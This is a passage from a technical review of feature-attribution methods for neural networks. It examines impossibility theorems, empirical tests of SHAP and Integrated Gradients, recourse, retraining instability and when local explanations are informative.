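Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, in experiments first published in 2022. They used five tabular and three image datasets, and for each one they trained ten small networks and examined twenty inputs. They used the scores to try to answer the questions about recourse and spurious features from the theorem's two corollaries.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that examine the model only near the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

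These results are the best reply to the complaint that the examples are contrived, because nobody designed the networks to defeat an attribution method. In the image results, the gradient failed even though it isn't complete, so completeness can't be the only obstacle there. The gradient may have failed because it describes an image network over a much smaller range than the test covered, which is the weakness that $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.01)$ illustrates.

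### Evidence from language models

Several studies from 2026 compare attributions with the effects of real changes in larger networks, though none of them repeats the 2022 tests.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models were given only a prediction's SHAP values and asked whether a change to the input would make the output higher, lower or about the same. They were right 53% of the time. Always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time (28 of 60 cases), and with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. Adding a written explanation of the SHAP values raised the accuracy to 58%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement either.

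Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and computed attributions for the classifiers. Then they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

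For a classifier with one hidden layer, the size of the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the size of the effects, over 116 features. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.16 for SHAP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients, neither distinguishable from zero. For a linear classifier, the plain weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients both had −0.05.

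The test was biased against the scores, so this result supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences and took the baseline from 100 sentences of the same kind. For the linear classifier, the averaged score is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's means in the two samples, and the sign of that difference is mostly sampling noise. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among active features, their average correlation with the direction of the effect of removing a feature was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the other one. These correlations are still weak, perhaps partly because the scores explained a classifier but were tested on GPT-2.

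The same study also tested edited sentences. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activity had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%, barely above chance.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. To study how a suggestion in the prompt changes a language model's reasoning about ethical dilemmas, they trained a module that edits the model's internal activity at each token, so that the model responds as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They used Integrated Gradients, with no edits as the baseline, to score how much each edit contributed, then removed edits one at a time and measured the effect. The median correlation between scores and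 effects was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Scoring each edit by its size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53.

Half of the edits in each comparison were chosen for having the highest scores, so the correlations largely show that high-scoring edits matter more than randomly chosen ones. Removing an edit moves it all the way back to its baseline. Integrated Gradients takes this kind of change into account, so its success here doesn't conflict with the theorem, which concerns changes that stop short of the baseline.

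Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that the theorem doesn't apply to some modern networks. One example is OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, the router's choices switch abruptly, causing jumps in the output that the gradient doesn't reflect. With 200 steps along the line, the median gap between the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced the gap to 17%. Nguyen concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to this model because Integrated Gradients isn't complete for it.

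This is correct for that one network but helps little, because a mixture-of-experts model could also have a router that always picks the same experts. Integrated Gradients is complete for such models, and if they are flexible enough to imitate $A$ and $B$, no test can tell all of them apart. Adding models with jumps to the class can't improve a worst-case rate.

Nguyen also found that deleting tokens in order of their scores worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the predicted tokens, and that revealing them in order of their scores worked better for 78%. How well the scores did correlated only weakly with how far they were from being complete (−0.26 and −0.22). As in the experiment by Im and colleagues, the tests removed whole pieces of the input, and a random order is easy to beat.

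Together, these studies support using attributions to find parts of a network or prompt whose removal would matter, but give much less support for using attributions to predict the direction of a smaller change's effect.

### Comparisons with a baseline

Defenders of Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also say that the theorem concerns a task the methods were not designed for. Sundararajan and colleagues defined attribution relative to a baseline from the start, and their definition does not cover what happens when a feature's value is raised.

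A study from weather science supports this defence. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate what each kind of explanation should look like without using the network. They did this separately for gradients and for methods that use a baseline. They found that the two families measure different things and differ most clearly in sign. A gradient and an Integrated Gradients score can therefore have opposite signs and both be correct.

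The defence is sound under the definitions, but people use the scores for local questions. The clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues cite is a prominent example. Ruishan Liu and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2021. Their system, Trial Pathfinder, used records of patients with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed trials under different combinations of eligibility criteria. For each combination they calculated the hazard ratio, the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that the Shapley value of a criterion was the average change in the hazard ratio from adding it, over all combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues took a value near zero to mean that the criterion had no effect.

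A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a trial has an age limit and a kidney test, and the hazard ratios are as follows:

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Age limit only | 0.70 |
| Kidney test only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding the age limit lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10 if it comes first and raises it by 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The kidney test also gets zero. Yet dropping either one from a trial that has both would change the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70. Dropping both would change nothing, which is the only conclusion about dropping criteria that completeness guarantees. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes the Shapley value, in which contributions can cancel like this, from what a feature adds when all the others are already available. The second measure is closer to what someone editing an existing list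 of criteria needs to know.

Liu and colleagues' practical conclusion may well still be right. After relaxing the criteria, they found that the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio shifted by only 0.05 on average. They calculated this directly for the new set of criteria, so it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a Shapley value. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* likewise refers to simulations of lung-cancer trials in which the hazard ratio varied little across combinations of criteria. If it varies little across all of them, no single criterion can have a large effect in any combination, so there are no large effects to cancel out in the average. The evidence for dropping the criteria is this narrow range of hazard ratios, which a Shapley value near zero can't establish.

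### What a short summary can keep

Any list of a few numbers leaves out most of what a deep network does, just as a map leaves out most of the landscape, so it may seem unfair to criticize attributions for losing information.

A summary can lose nearly all the information in its source and still answer the question it is meant for. A town's median income reveals almost nothing about any one resident, but it guarantees that at least half of the residents earn no more than that amount. Complete and linear scores provide no such guarantee for local counterfactual questions, and the information they lose is what the applicant or the hospital asked for.

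The problem does not come from using a single number either. The change in output when the feature moves from 0 to 1 is also a single number, and it is +1 for model $A$ and −1 for model $B$. This change does not reflect the output at the baseline of 3, which the attribution does take into account, so a user who wants both pieces of information needs both numbers.

### A baseline close to the input

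The theorem assumes that some baselines lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A natural response is to choose one inside it.

For a one-feature model this works well in the recourse test. For models $A$, $B$ and $C$, with an input of 0 and a neighbourhood from −1 to 1, moving the baseline from 3 to 0.5 changes the scores from 2, 2 and −5 to −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Models $A$ and $C$, which rise near the input, now share a score, and $B$, which falls, has the opposite score. Because the baseline is above the input, a negative score means that the output rises, and this rule is correct for every one-feature model that rises or falls steadily across the neighbourhood. The proof of the theorem fails here because changing the model outside the neighbourhood no longer affects the score.

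The improvement has limits, even with all the baselines inside:

- The hospital's question about the watermark remains unanswerable from the score. The model $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25)$ rises from 0 to 0.25 and is back at 0 when $x$ reaches 0.5, so it scores 0. So does a model that is flat across the neighbourhood.
- A distribution of baselines on both sides of the input can cancel out. If the baselines range evenly from −1 to 1, the models $x$ and $-x$ both score 0, although one rises and the other falls.
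- Other features can interfere if their baselines are far away. For $x_1x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0.9, −3), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give $x_1$ a score of −0.1. Since $x_1$ is above its baseline, the score suggests that the output falls as $x_1$ rises, but at this input it rises.

If the model is smooth, keeping every feature close enough to its baseline makes the interference negligible. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's formula splits the attribution into the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. For Integrated Gradients on a smooth model, halving the distance to the baseline roughly halves the first part and cuts the remainder to about a quarter, so the score per unit of change approaches the gradient. Under the bank's multiplicative rule, using the typical applicant as the baseline gives income a score of 12 for a difference of 20, or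 0.6 per unit. A baseline with an income of 59 and 2.1 years of history gives 0.205 per unit, close to the true rate of 0.2. The attribution then has the gradient's strengths and weaknesses, one of which is that it doesn't show how far from the input it can be trusted.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) applied a practical version of this idea to house prices, with one comparable house as the baseline for each valuation. It checked whether the scores for floor area and building grade pointed toward higher prices and the scores for traffic noise toward lower ones. Comparisons between pairs of houses passed this check most often for all three features. This is encouraging, but the check compared the scores with what people expect of the housing market. A model that had learned an unusual effect of noise would fail it even if the scores described the model correctly. Comparable houses can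 also differ considerably in any one feature.

A nearby baseline doesn't provide the comparison that many users wanted. The second baseline above scores 12.39, so its attributions add up to −0.39 and don't explain why the applicant scored 28 points below a typical one.

For the applicant considering a specific raise, the ideal baseline is the same person with an income of 70. That baseline scores 14, and every complete method that gives unchanged features zero must assign income the whole difference of −2, so the raise would increase the score by 2. This answer doesn't depend on a path or on averaging over orders, because it is the difference between two runs of the model.

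## Desirable properties that exclude one another

Some theorems show that certain desirable properties can't hold together, whatever the attributions are for. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues isn't one of them, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity. Most of the proofs of conflict are short, and each conflict can be avoided, usually by weakening one of the properties or accepting a different kind of explanation.

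### One attribution for each linear piece

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The gradient is the same throughout a region, so someone who wants to know how the model behaves there may expect the attribution to be the same too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property weak dependence on the input. An attribution has it if it depends only on the weights and constant term of the linear function for the input's region.

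Consider a function with two pieces:

$$f(x) = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3x - 2$ after that. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires a score of 4 at $x = 2$ and 7 at $x = 3$. Both inputs lie on the same piece, so weak dependence requires equal scores.

This version of the conflict already arises for $f(x) = x$, where the score has to be $x$, so Srinivas and Fleuret use a weaker definition of completeness. The scores don't have to add up to any particular total, but the input, the baseline and the attributions at both must be enough to calculate the difference in output. The gradient meets this requirement for a linear model, where a slope of 1 over a distance of 3 gives a difference of 3, but not for the two-piece function $f$. The function $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ is similar to $f$ but bends at 2 instead of 1. Both functions have a slope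 of 1 at the baseline and 3 at $x = 3$, but between those points $f$ rises by 7 and the other function by 5.

Replacing the gradient with another attribution doesn't resolve the conflict. With $n$ features, a linear piece has $n + 1$ numbers ($n$ weights and a constant), but an attribution has only $n$. Some pairs of different pieces must therefore share an attribution, so the attribution can't determine which output is correct. This argument assumes that the attribution varies continuously with the weights and the constant. Without that assumption, one could encode two numbers as one by interleaving their digits, which would satisfy both definitions but wouldn't be useful. The conflict disappears for networks without constants, or when the input and the baseline lie on the same piece.

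Integrated Gradients keeps completeness and gives up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the result with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

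At all three inputs, the output rises three times as fast with $x_1$ as with $x_2$, yet the ranking of the two features reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but the ranking correctly reflects the whole line from the baseline to each input. For the input (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of that line lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger effect.

Their remedy is to give scores to the network's biases, the constants it adds inside and outside its ReLUs. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the output equals the sum of each feature times its gradient. A bias works like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so with biases the formula becomes

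$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}$$

The full-gradient representation consists of the gradient and all the bias terms in the second sum. The two-piece function has one bias, the −1 inside the ReLU. For $x > 1$, the gradient is 3 and the bias term is 2 × (−1) = −2. Both properties now hold, because these two numbers are the same at $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ and give the correct outputs, 3 × 2 − 2 = 4 and 3 × 3 − 2 = 7.

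The drawback is that some credit no longer goes to features. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the constant outside the ReLU gets the whole output of 1 and the feature gets nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to an answer that depends on the choice of baseline, but anyone who accepts the sensitivity axiom will object. The bias terms also depend on how the network is built. The formulas $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $3x - 2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ compute the same function, but above $x = 1$ the first assigns −2 to the constant inside the ReLU and the second assigns it to the constant outside. Only the total of the bias terms is the same for all equivalent networks.

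For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose FullGrad, which overlays the bias terms on the image and adds them up. When they blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, the network's output changed less with FullGrad's scores than with those of four other methods. But FullGrad gives each pixel a single number, so the impossibility result also applies to it, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

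### Advice that has to change direction

For a rejected applicant, an attribution is most useful if it shows which way to change the input. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, ask whether a method can always do this and also treat similar people alike. They assume a person can change the input by at most a distance $\delta$. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some input within that distance would satisfy the person, the attribution points towards one such input. Only the attribution's direction matters, not its length, and if several directions would work, it can point in any of them. The method is robust if it is continuous, so that a small enough change in the input changes the attribution only slightly.

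Suppose a bank makes personal loans of up to \$40,000 and mortgages of \$60,000 or more, and rejects every request in between. Applicants can raise or lower their request by at most \$12,000.

| Amount requested | What would get a loan | Sign of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Above \$40,000 and below \$48,000 | asking for less | negative |
| \$48,000 to \$52,000 | asking for less or for more | either |
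| Above \$52,000 and below \$60,000 | asking for more | positive |

The score is negative at \$45,000 and positive at \$55,000. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero indicates no direction of change, even though every rejected applicant has at least one way to get a loan. Therefore, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous for this bank.

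The conflict arises only when people can change their request by at least half the width of the rejected interval but less than all of it. If they could change it by only \$8,000, those who asked for around \$50,000 would have no way to get a loan, so the score could pass through zero there without misleading anyone. If they could change it by \$20,000, everyone in the interval could get a loan by asking for less, so the score could stay negative throughout.

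Fokkema and colleagues proved that for any distance $\delta$ there is a continuous model with this problem, provided that the person's goal depends only on the model's outputs and is neither already met nor impossible. The model can be as simple as $x^2$. Someone who wants to raise its output should move left if they start well to the left of zero, and right if they start well to the right. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives a score of $2x$. This score is zero at $x = 0$, even though a move in either direction would raise the output.

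Integrated Gradients can fail for many people at once. Suppose the model is $e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at zero, the baseline is 0, and people want to lower their output. The score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides of the peak. If a negative score means "move left", everyone gets that advice, but people more than $\delta$ to the right of the peak can lower their output only by moving right. Reversing the signs would move the failure to the left side.

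The group also built an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. One rejected picture had almost no contrast, so darkening either the person or the background would have helped. The gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave all the pixels a very small negative score, and one version of LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, gave them all a large positive one. Following any of these scores would have left the contrast unchanged.

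Both properties can hold if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the attribution can then point from the input to the nearest accepted one, provided people may change any feature. If the bank stopped offering mortgages, it could give someone who asked for \$47,000 a score of −7 and someone who asked for \$55,000 a score of −15. A linear classifier always has a convex set of accepted inputs, but most neural networks don't.

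For other models too, the direction to the nearest accepted input always provides recourse when that input is within reach. Under fairly mild conditions, the direction also varies continuously wherever there is a single nearest input. The bank's advice jumps only at \$50,000, where \$40,000 and \$60,000 are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing such points as rare, since everyone close to one has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. They still put recourse ahead of continuity when the two conflict, which seems right because a sudden change in correct advice is less harmful than no advice.

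They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single attribution. Someone who asked for \$50,000 would be told that either direction works. If the set includes only options within reach, there is still a jump at \$48,000, where the option of asking for more appears, but the earlier advice remains correct. The bank could avoid this jump too by always listing both changes, such as −7 and +13 for a request of \$47,000, and letting applicants decide which they can manage.

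### No explanation fits everywhere

Whether an explanation is good also depends on where the user wants it to hold. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods can all be seen as fitting a linear model to a more complicated one. They differ in how they measure the fit and in the neighbourhood, meaning the set of points at which they compare the two models:

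- The gradient uses points as close to the input as possible, and SmoothGrad uses points scattered around it.
- Integrated Gradients uses points on the line from a baseline of zeros to the input.
- LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion use copies of the input with some features set to zero, and weight the copies differently.

Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any class of simple models used for explanation. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that a model in this class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. This follows almost directly from the definition of $d$, because every model in the class has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input is enough to prove the claim.

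Model $A$ from the proof of the impossibility theorem shows what this means. It rises from −1 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then falls to −2 at $x = 3$. The input is 0 and the baseline is 3. We can turn each explanation into a straight line through the output at 0:

| Explanation | Slope | Largest error from −1 to 1 | Error at 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, per unit of change | −⅔ | 1⅔ | 0 |
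| Best single line from −1 to 3 | −¼ | 1¼ | 1¼ |

The first two lines are each exact in one place but far off in another. Any straight line is off by at least 1¼ somewhere between −1 and 3.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may have to span the whole range of inputs. For values between −1 and 1, the gradient of $A$ is exact, as it is in every smaller neighbourhood. The theorem does rule out calling a method the most faithful without specifying the neighbourhood.

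Experiments can mislead for the same reason. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and tested which methods best identified the least important features. When the test set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When it added random noise to them, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group performed best when the test changed the inputs in the same way as its own methods. This may explain some of the contradictory benchmark results.

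Users can avoid this conflict in two ways. They can choose the neighbourhood first, and then the best explanation is the simple model that fits best there. Or they can use a model that belongs to the class of explanations, such as a linear one, so that $d$ is zero.

Han and colleagues use the second case as a test for choosing methods. They argue that a method should recover the weights of a linear model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME pass. Integrated Gradients and SHAP fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is a poor reason to reject them, since dividing by that value recovers the weight unless the value is zero. Han and colleagues also note that a slight change to Integrated Gradients would let it pass.

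### Rankings that change after retraining

So far the model has stayed fixed. Caraker and colleagues ask what happens to a ranking of features when a company retrains its model on the same kind of data. They use global importance scores, such as each feature's average absolute SHAP score over a dataset, and consider three properties:

- The ranking matches each model, in that it never places one feature above another if the model gives the other a higher score.
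- It stays the same after retraining.
- It orders every pair of features, without ties.

Suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that orders every pair of features must put one of these first, say income. If the ranking stays the same after retraining, it also puts income first for the second model, even though that model relies more on the debt ratio. The same problem arises with the first model if the debt ratio comes first, so no ranking can order every pair, stay the same after retraining, and match each model's reliance on its features.

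Caraker and colleagues define a match more strictly, requiring the ranking to place one feature above another whenever the model does. Under that definition, the conflict arises even without the third property, because no fixed ranking can match both of the lender's models and a tie matches neither. The conflict requires all three properties only under the looser definition above, which also allows ties as a solution.

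The proof assumes that training can produce models that disagree about which feature in the pair is more important. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The assumption is reasonable when two features play identical roles in the data, because swapping them in a good model gives another model that is just as accurate. Correlation alone does not guarantee such disagreement. The flip rate measures how often models from different training runs disagree about the order, and its maximum is 50%. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of only 2%.

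Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They think the true share is probably higher, because their survey had little statistical power to detect moderate instability. But their experimental design may have inflated the share, since each retraining also used a different split between training and test data. When they kept the split fixed for the breast cancer data, the share of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% dropped from 37% to 23%. Methods other than SHAP can be unstable too. In a comparison on the same dataset, permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the effect, was unstable for 91% of pairs, compared with 41% for SHAP.

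One remedy, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages the importance scores. If two features are interchangeable, their averages converge, and the analyst reports a tie. A statistical test on the differences between the models' scores indicates which pairs to treat as tied. DASH gives up the requirement to order every pair of features.

In experiments on artificial data, averaging over 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. For the two tumour measurements, the rate was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. But the experiment had only 50 models in total, so if each average used distinct models, every average of 50 included all of them and no flip was possible. The group's formula requires about 120 models to reduce this pair's flip rate to 5%.

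Averaging also describes what models of a given kind tend to do, which may differ from what a particular model does. United States law requires a lender to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues argue that citing income is a coin flip if another training run would have cited the debt ratio, and they recommend naming both. But a particular model rejected the applicant, and that model may have relied almost entirely on income. The average is therefore more useful to a scientist studying credit risk than to the applicant. Caraker and colleagues also call a fairness audit of a single model a coin flip because the result may change after retraining, but the model's reliance on the feature may change too.

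They checked their proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The full project contains 305 theorems and lemmas. The main impossibility theorem assumes nothing about the models beyond the Rashomon property, but the formulas for the severity of the instability also depend on other assumptions. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times a model's decision trees use it, which held only roughly in the group's own tests. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from these assumptions, but not that trained models satisfy them.

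Caraker and colleagues also claim that only two families of methods exist. One ranks the features of a single model, and the other averages over models and reports ties. They overlook methods that don't use the models at all. Alphabetical order, for instance, never changes after retraining and orders every pair of features. It is a useless ranking, but it shows that a method can have both of these properties if it gives up matching each model.

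### Global scores, local scores and the data

In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) look for conflicts between different uses of importance scores. A score can be local, for one case, or global, for a whole dataset, and it can describe a model or the data itself. They propose that these scores should agree in certain ways, and prove that this agreement conflicts with axioms other researchers had accepted.

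One conflict is between local and global scores. It seems natural for a feature's global score to be the average of its local scores, just as the global value of a set of features is the average of its local values. For explaining data, however, Amnon Catav and colleagues proposed three different axioms. A feature's importance must be at least as large as what the feature adds when all the others are known. Removing other features from the analysis must never increase that importance. The importance must also be the smallest that meets these two conditions. The only score that satisfies all three is Marginal Contribution Importance (MCI), the largest contribution the feature makes to any set of other features.

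MCI answers an objection to the Shapley value from Kumar and colleagues, who showed that adding a copy of a feature changes everyone's share. With MCI, a copy doesn't dilute the original's score, because each can get full credit for what it adds when the other is missing. But taking the largest contribution doesn't fit with averaging. The proof by Harel and colleagues uses two cases and two features. Their printed calculation contains arithmetic slips, but the conclusion holds with the numbers corrected:

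| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average of the cases | Computed from the average values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of the first feature alone | 0 | 1 | ½ | |
| Value of the second feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Value of both | 2 | 1 | 1½ | |
| **MCI of the first feature** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **½** |
| **MCI of the second feature** | **2** | **1** | **1½** | **1** |

In case 1, the first feature contributes most when the second is already known, and in case 2 it contributes most on its own. MCI uses the largest contribution in each case, so the average of the local scores is 1. When the values are averaged over the two cases, the feature adds ½ whether or not the second is known, so the global score is ½.

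The Shapley value avoids this conflict because it is linear in the values. In the example, it gives ½ and 1 whether the local scores are averaged or the global scores are computed directly. With these axioms, an analyst can therefore have global scores that are averages of local ones, or scores that copies don't dilute, but not both. Averaging absolute SHAP scores, the usual practice, doesn't preserve the agreement between local and global scores, because taking absolute values isn't linear.

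Harel and colleagues prove another conflict between explaining a model and explaining data. They suggest that if a model predicts the data perfectly, each feature should have the same importance in the model as in the data. Suppose a dataset records people's height in both centimetres and inches, and height determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only centimetres and another uses only inches. The dummy axiom gives inches a score of zero in the first model, so inches must also score zero in the data. The same reasoning applied to the second model gives centimetres a score of zero in the data. Both features then score zero even though height determines the outcome, which violates another of their requirements, that at least one feature in a set must have a non-zero score if the set has any value.

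The dummy axiom, which gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use, is derived from SHAP, but conditional SHAP doesn't satisfy it. Suppose one model reads a measurement in centimetres and another reads the same measurement in inches. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the two columns for both models, so their attributions agree with each other and with the data. A scientist studying the outcome, unlike an auditor of the model, therefore has reason to give up the dummy axiom.

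### What each result gives up

| Result | Properties in conflict | What a user can give up |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and Fleuret | completeness; dependence only on the linear piece | the restriction to one score per feature |
| Fokkema and colleagues | pointing towards recourse; continuity | continuity at some inputs, or having a single answer |
| Han and colleagues | a simple explanation; a close fit in every neighbourhood | a close fit outside the chosen neighbourhood |
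| Caraker and colleagues | matching each model; stability after retraining; ordering every pair | an order for interchangeable features |
| Harel and colleagues, local and global scores | the MCI axioms; global scores that average local ones | either one |
| Harel and colleagues, models and data | the dummy axiom; equal scores for the data and a perfect model; some credit for useful features | the dummy axiom, or agreement with the data |

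The conflicts in the first three rows come from the shape of the model. They do not arise with a linear model, because it has only one piece, its accepted inputs form a convex set, and a linear explanation fits it everywhere.

Interchangeable features remain a problem with linear models, because two linear models can make the same predictions from different columns, such as one measurement recorded in both centimetres and inches. The bank then has to decide whether its scores should describe the model it uses, the models it might have trained, or the applicants in its data.

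## Which assumptions and added information make attributions informative

An attribution can reveal a model's slope to someone who knows that the model is linear, but not to someone who knows only that it is a neural network. How much someone learns from an explanation depends on what they already know. Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and three colleagues turned this idea into a definition in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The first version, from August 2025, was titled *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, and the November 2026 revision has a new definition.

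### What an explanation rules out

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models the bank might be using, as far as the applicant knows. It could be all decision trees, for example. The bank reports the prediction $f(x_0)$ for the applicant $x_0$, which leaves the models

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

It then adds an explanation $E(f, x_0)$, such as the gradient or the SHAP scores, which leaves

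$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

Almost every explanation rules out some models, but ruling them out can be useless. For a decision tree, a zero gradient at an income of 60 shows only that the output doesn't jump at exactly 60, and it could still jump at 60.001.

The group therefore compares what the remaining models can predict. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other applicants, and consider every pattern of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ sometimes allows fewer patterns than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$:

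$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $|_S$ means that only the outputs on the sample count. A method is informative for $\mathcal{F}$ if this holds for every model and almost every input once the sample is large enough. It is fully uninformative if it almost never holds, however large the sample.

An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative. A gradient is also faithful but uninformative if the applicant could have worked it out in advance, for instance because every model in $\mathcal{F}$ is linear with a slope of 1 in each feature.

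The main results for attributions come in pairs:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; those with bounded gradients; all polynomials | functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate; polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of bounded depth |

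### Gradients that change slowly

Suppose the applicant knows that the score is a linear function of income and that an income of 60 scores 54. The line could have any slope, so the score at 70 could be anything. If the applicant also learns that the gradient is 0.5, the score at 70 must be 59.

Now suppose the applicant knows only that the score stays within 0.02 of some straight line. The bank's formula might be

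$$\text{score} = 24 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 0.01 \sin\big(100\,(\text{income} - 60)\big)$$

The wiggle never moves the score by more than 0.01, but at an income of 60 it changes the gradient from 0.5 to −0.5. A raise to 70 still adds 4.99 points, although the gradient suggests a loss of 5. With a faster or slower wiggle, a line of any slope could have a gradient of −0.5 at this point, so the gradient doesn't rule out any slope. The general proof changes the model only in a neighbourhood of $x_0$ that contains none of the sampled applicants, so their scores stay exactly the same. Running the model at incomes of 60 and 70 would be far more useful here than the gradient, because the two scores give the slope of the line to within 0.004.

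Limiting the steepness of the function doesn't help, since a gentle slope can still reverse over a very short distance. The gradient becomes informative only if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. As an example, take a model with one feature whose slope always lies between −1 and 1. At the input, the output is 0 and the slope is 1. From the prediction alone, the output half a unit to the right could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The gradient narrows this range by an amount that depends on the limit:

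| Greatest change in slope per unit | Possible outputs half a unit to the right |
|---|---:|
| no limit | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.498 to 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 |

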